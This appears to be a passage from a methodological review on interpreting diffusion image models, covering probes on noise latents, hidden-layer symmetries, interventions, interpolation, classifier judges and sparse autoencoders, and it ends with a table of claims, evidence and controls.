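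To find out how much of this comes from the noise level alone, Chen and colleagues took finished faces, added fresh noise to match each step, and trained the same kind of probe on them. At the starting noise level, where the finished face has a weight of only 0.7 percent in the mixture, this probe's accuracy for "Smiling" was 50.4 percent. The probe trained on the real noise latents reached 60.9 percent, which is 10.5 percentage points higher, and the gap peaked at 14.4 points later in generation. For "Male", the gap averaged only about 3 points and disappeared at three or four of the 20 steps tested.

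Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Probes trained on shuffled CIFAR-10 labels often memorised their training examples, with a median accuracy of 95 percent, but scored 10.03 percent on new ones. On MNIST, when the researchers generated images from the same noise latents with a stochastic DDPM sampler, accuracy fell to chance in every confidence group, between 9.8 and 10.2 percent. The probe can predict the label from the noise only because a deterministic sampler maps each noise latent to one image.

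That tie is a property of the seed-to-image map and doesn't require any particular internal representation. The Gaussian approximation involves no neural network, yet under it any attribute that is a weighted sum of pixel values is also a weighted sum of noise values, so a linear probe could read it from the noise without error.

The MNIST results fit this account. Linear discriminant analysis recovered 92 percent of the labels from the noise latents in the most confident group and 66 percent in the least confident one, while the convolutional probes recovered 84 and 29 percent. If the linear discriminant analysis figures hold for new noise latents, the convolutional probes failed to recover information that a simpler method can find. Semantic accessibility would then depend heavily on the choice of probe, which Chen and colleagues describe as part of its definition.

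These results suggest comparing a probe trained on a layer's activations with a control, the same kind of probe trained on the noisy state that enters the network. If the control detects smiling just as well, the layer may contain that information only because the input did.

### The same pictures from different internals

Wang and colleagues trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on separate sets of faces, and the two models turned the same noise into similar pictures. Only the U-Net has an h-space, so the geometry the models share can't be a property of h-space. That geometry may reflect the training data more than either network's internals.

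Formulas that ignore those internals support this reading. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) predicted the individual images that trained networks generate from given noise. They used the training data and assumed that each part of the output depends only on a nearby patch of the input and that the network treats patches alike wherever they occur. They tuned the patch size to the trained networks but did not otherwise examine the networks' internals. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the most accurate formula so far combines these assumptions with a kind of locality derived from the data. Kamb and Ganguli's theory covers only purely convolutional networks, so it may not extend to text-to-image models, which use attention.

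There is also a mathematical reason why the same input-output behaviour can hide different internals. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two linear layers. If the first layer multiplies its input by W₁ and the second multiplies the result by W₂, one can insert any invertible matrix Q and its inverse between them:

W₂ · W₁ · x = (W₂Q⁻¹) · (QW₁) · x

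Each input still produces the same picture, but the activations in the middle are different. Suppose adding a smile changes two activations by (1, 0) and adding glasses changes them by (0, 1). If Q adds the second activation to the first, the change for a smile is still (1, 0), but the change for glasses becomes (1, 1). The two directions were perpendicular and are now 45 degrees apart, and the step for glasses is 1.41 times as long.

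A linear probe can still recover both attributes after this change, so the claim that the layer encodes an attribute linearly is fairly robust. Claims about angles and distances are much less robust. For example, the pullback metric relies on distances in h-space, so it would give different lengths for two networks that behave identically.

Nonlinear networks allow some exact changes of this kind, though fewer. In a network with ReLU activations, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, or add a neuron with any incoming weights and no outgoing ones. The added neuron could track smiling perfectly and have no effect on the picture, so a successful probe doesn't establish that the network uses the information the probe detects.

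Braun and colleagues adjusted a digit classifier's weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 training digits, laid out as a grid, formed an image of two elephants. The classifier's predicted labels stayed the same on the entire training set.

This shows what is possible, but ordinary training may rarely produce anything so strange. Before the adjustment, the same classifier's activations were organised by digit. The researchers also prove that, in the linear case, the solutions least sensitive to noise in the weights all have the same pattern of similarities between activations. Low test error and robustness to noisy inputs do not guarantee this shared pattern. If training favours solutions that tolerate noisy weights, separately trained networks may have similar internal representations too, but this has to be measured separately.

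*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) found such a difference between two networks that were not built to show it. Both networks produce the same picture of a skull by converting each pixel's coordinates into its colour. One evolved through an open-ended search called Picbreeder, and the researchers trained the other by gradient descent to match the picture. The hidden neurons of the evolved network broke the picture into orderly parts, while those of the trained network were disorganised. Each network draws only one picture, so both are much simpler than a text-to-image model.

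Diffusion models can also draw two attributes correctly without representing them separately. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024) trained models to draw a bright spot at a requested horizontal and vertical position. When the training data covered one coordinate less evenly than the other, the models still learned the two together. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may not represent each coordinate separately. A grid of pictures in which the spot moves neatly along rows and columns would not reveal whether they do.

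### What interventions add

The best way to address these doubts is to change the activations directly. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be observationally equivalent and still behave differently under intervention. In the example with smiling and glasses, adding (0, 1) to the original network's activations adds glasses. In the altered network, the second layer undoes the mixing, which converts (0, 1) into (−1, 1). The same shift therefore adds glasses and removes the smile, although the two networks produced identical images before the intervention.

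Kumar and colleagues made a similar comparison by varying individual weights in their skull networks. The weights in the evolved network controlled meaningful features of the picture far better than those in the trained one. No one could have predicted this difference from the two finished skull images alone.

Where an intervention is made limits what it can show about the model's internal representations. The colour edits in FLUX.1, for example, changed the latent between two denoising steps, so they did not show how the denoiser's layers arrange colour. Moving the noise latent or the prompt embedding has the same limitation, because every layer then receives a different input.

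How the researcher found the direction also matters. Kwon and colleagues trained their smile shift in h-space to produce smiles. With 32,768 numbers to adjust, an optimiser may find a shift that makes faces smile even though the activations of ordinary smiling faces never move that way. A stricter test is to compute the direction from observation alone, as Haas and colleagues did with average activations, and then add it to new faces. If this produces smiles while the activations stay within their normal range, the network probably uses that direction in ordinary generation.

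Removing a direction from a layer's activations tests whether the network depends on it. For example, if removing a smile direction eliminates the smile but leaves the rest of the face intact, that is good evidence of dependence. The result is harder to interpret if the smile remains, because the U-Net's skip connections may carry the same information around the layer.

### Pictures between the training examples

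A model that generates a faint smile, halfway between a frown and a grin, appears to represent degrees of smiling. In *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model must be trained on faint smiles to generate them. They used classifiers to select up to 60,000 CelebA faces that were either clearly smiling or clearly not, and trained a diffusion model only on those faces.

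Ordinary sampling produced almost only faces that were clearly smiling or clearly not smiling. Steering generation with a classifier towards "smiling" and "not smiling" at the same time produced many faces with mild smiles. The method also produced intermediate ages and hair colours. It worked with a transformer in place of the U-Net. It worked less well with only 5,000 training faces, some of which the model memorised.

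The selected faces may include a few mild smiles. Deschenaux and colleagues estimate that 15 or more errors among 60,000 faces would be very unlikely, even if each of the five classifiers in the final filter were wrong 15 percent of the time. That estimate assumes the classifiers make independent mistakes, which is doubtful because all five are likely to make mistakes on the same ambiguous faces.

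A synthetic version removes this problem. Every training picture showed a white circle in the left or right fifth of the frame. With the same double steering, 78 percent of the generated pictures had a circle in the gap between these two areas, averaged over ten runs. The result depended partly on the steering classifier. When the classifier's output changed abruptly in the gap, 73 percent of the circles appeared there, compared with slightly more than 90 percent when it changed gradually.

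The researchers also interpolated without a classifier. They inverted two real faces halfway to pure noise, combined the noisy states with slerp and denoised the result. The evidence is a set of example pictures, in which the faces in the middle have mild smiles. With the noise schedule they used, each face still has a weight of about 0.7 at the halfway point, so the method partly blends two visible faces. Repeating the interpolation with fresh noise latents would better test the seed-to-image map.

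Intermediate values can arise without any representation of an attribute. Zhengdao Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, shows this with a training set of just two numbers, −1 and +1. A denoiser that fitted this set perfectly would return one of the two every time. Small networks trained with a penalty on large weights instead learned a smoother function, which Chen approximates with three straight pieces. A noisy value x then ends at

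x / (1 − δ) if x lies between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ

and at the nearer training point otherwise. The number δ is between 0 and 1, and a stronger penalty makes it smaller. With δ = 0.4, a noisy value of 0.3 ends at 0.5, which is not in the training set, while 0.7 ends at 1. With a perfect fit, both would end at 1. The network fills the gap because it can't bend its function sharply enough, and nothing in it stands for a scale from −1 to +1.

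The same smoothing can produce samples unlike any in the training data. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a model on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Among 100 million generated samples, some fell between neighbouring clusters, where there was no training data. Such samples became rarer with more training data and when the researchers moved the last cluster from 3 to 4. In another experiment, no training picture contained the same shape twice, but some generated pictures did. A model trained on photographs of hands drew extra fingers, which the researchers attribute to the same smoothing.

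A mild smile and a sixth finger may have the same cause, though people count only the smile as a success. A plausible in-between picture is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a scale. How well an attribute interpolates may depend on how far apart its images are in pixel terms. Mouths at different stages of a smile look much alike, but two views of a rotated object may not, and Deschenaux and colleagues report that their models struggled to cover the full range of 3D rotations.

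Aithal and colleagues found that samples outside the training distribution fluctuated much more during the last few sampling steps than valid samples did. On synthetic data, a threshold on this fluctuation removed over 95 percent of the out-of-distribution samples and kept 96 percent of the valid ones. The same check could show whether the model stably generates the images in the middle of an interpolation line, though the threshold would first need to be calibrated on ordinary samples.

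### Depending on an outside judge

Most of these experiments use another network to classify what a picture contains, and its mistakes can look like properties of the diffusion model. Random mistakes make an effect look smaller. If an edit makes 60 percent of faces smile and the classifier mislabels 10 percent of smiling faces and 10 percent of the others, the measured share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 percent.

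Systematic mistakes are worse because they can make an effect appear where there is none. Some of the pictures that Deschenaux and colleagues' classifier placed between blond and black hair showed blond hair in dim light or black hair in bright light. Measured with that classifier, a direction that only changes the lighting could appear to change hair colour, with smooth intermediate values.

A larger or more general judge can be less accurate than a simple one. In the same study, FaRL, a network trained to support many kinds of face analysis, distinguished blond from black hair with 89 percent accuracy, while a simple classifier trained on smaller versions of the same pictures reached 98 percent. In some easy cases, FaRL gave the wrong answer a probability above 0.999, so excluding low-confidence answers would not have caught these errors.

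Another problem with CLIP is that its score depends on the text the picture is compared with. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained an intervention to add spectacles to pictures from SDXL-Turbo, using about 1,000 prompts with and without spectacles. For "A photo of Jack Sparrow", they judged the version that changed the U-Net's later layers the most successful, but it had the lowest CLIP score, 0.246. The unedited picture scored 0.321, and the other two versions scored 0.325 and 0.327.

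The prompt doesn't mention spectacles, so a successful edit can lower the CLIP score. Someone who chose the layers by that score would have rejected the version that worked. But the edit may also have made the character less recognisable, which would justify a lower score. Scoring both pictures against "Jack Sparrow wearing spectacles" as well as the original prompt would help to separate the two effects.

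A measurement that doesn't rely on learned features avoids much of this. For example, Deschenaux and colleagues located their circles with an edge detector. For attributes that are harder to measure, such as age, people can check a sample of the pictures.

### Tools that work on activations

Several tools let researchers study the denoiser's activations directly. DreamReader, an open-source toolkit for text-to-image models, can record activations, copy them from one generation into another, switch off parts of the network and add learned directions. It covers the text encoder, the U-Net and the decoder, and researchers can choose which layers and steps to change. If an interpolation line suggests that smiling varies smoothly, tools like these can help locate the layers responsible.

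The results of the spectacles edit need the same caution as those of any other intervention. The edit was optimised for its effect, so it shows that the later layers can respond to a change in a small subspace, but it doesn't show that the model uses this subspace when the prompt asks for spectacles. The edit also worked on only some prompts, and the best layers were different for Jack Sparrow and Simba.

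DreamReader also supports stitching, in which a separate network learns to translate one model's activations into another's. Prakash and colleagues used it to move a steering direction from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the original. Successful stitching with a powerful translator is only weak evidence that two models represent things similarly, because the translator may be making up for large differences between them. The translator in the toolkit's published code example has about 640 million weights even with only one hidden layer. Success with a linear translator would be stronger evidence of similar representations, though not of similar behaviour. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, how well one network's activations linearly predicted another's depended mainly on the type of solution, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

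Sparse autoencoders, which ELROND applied to gradients of the prompt embedding, can also find a vocabulary of directions in a layer's activations. As *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) sets out, the autoencoder converts an activation vector x into a longer list of features h and then rebuilds x:

h = S(W_enc · x + b_enc)

rebuilt x = W_dec · h + b_dec

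The function S sets most features to zero, and training minimises the squared error between x and its reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the corresponding feature's value indicates how strongly that direction is present in x.

*CASL* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on U-Net activations, treating each position in the picture as a separate vector. It then uses labelled examples to connect selected autoencoder features with human concepts, and tests these connections by changing the activations along the features' directions and checking the effect.

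*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) acknowledges that naming the features remains difficult. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the parts of pictures where it is strongest. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that these parts often don't cause the activation, because self-attention mixes information from the whole picture. They traced each activation back to the input to find its causes, then tested those causes by inserting patches. One feature in a CLIP vision network seemed to detect an open mouth but also required eyes and a nose. Diffusion transformers also use self-attention, so the same mistake is likely there.

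The features the autoencoder finds also depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's activations by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the images unchanged, but errors in that neuron then count 100 times as much in the reconstruction loss, so the autoencoder may find different features. PCA on activations has the same weakness. Features that reappear after such a rescaling, or in a second training run of the autoencoder, are less likely to be artifacts of the method.

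### Claims, evidence and controls

The claims in this table run roughly from the weakest to the strongest. Evidence for one row does not establish the rows below it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The picture changes gradually along this line. | Distances between neighbouring pictures, with extra samples wherever a step is large | Lines between other noise latents, with the same prompt and spacing |
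| A probe can read the attribute from the noise latent. | Accuracy on new noise latents with a deterministic sampler | Shuffled labels, and the same noise latents with a stochastic sampler |
| Moving along this input direction changes the attribute. | The measured attribute over many noise latents, at several strengths and with both signs | Random directions of the same length, as in the ELROND experiments, and a judge that did not help to find the direction |
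| The geometry belongs to this network and not just to its training data. | A difference from other networks trained on similar data | The Gaussian prediction, and a second training run of the same network |
| The model has learned a continuous scale for the attribute. | Equal steps with similar effects across different subjects and prompts, including values missing from the training data | Attributes with no meaningful middle, and a smoothed denoiser with no such scale |
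| A layer carries the attribute. | A probe that works on activations from new pictures and prompts | The same kind of probe on the noisy state that enters the network |
| The layer carries it as a direction. | A linear probe whose output follows the measured degree of the attribute, including intermediate values | A nonlinear probe, and subjects absent from the probe's training set |
| The network uses this direction to produce the attribute. | Adding the direction creates the attribute and removing it weakens the attribute, with noise and prompt fixed | Shifts of normal size along other strong directions, and a direction found by observation instead of optimisation |
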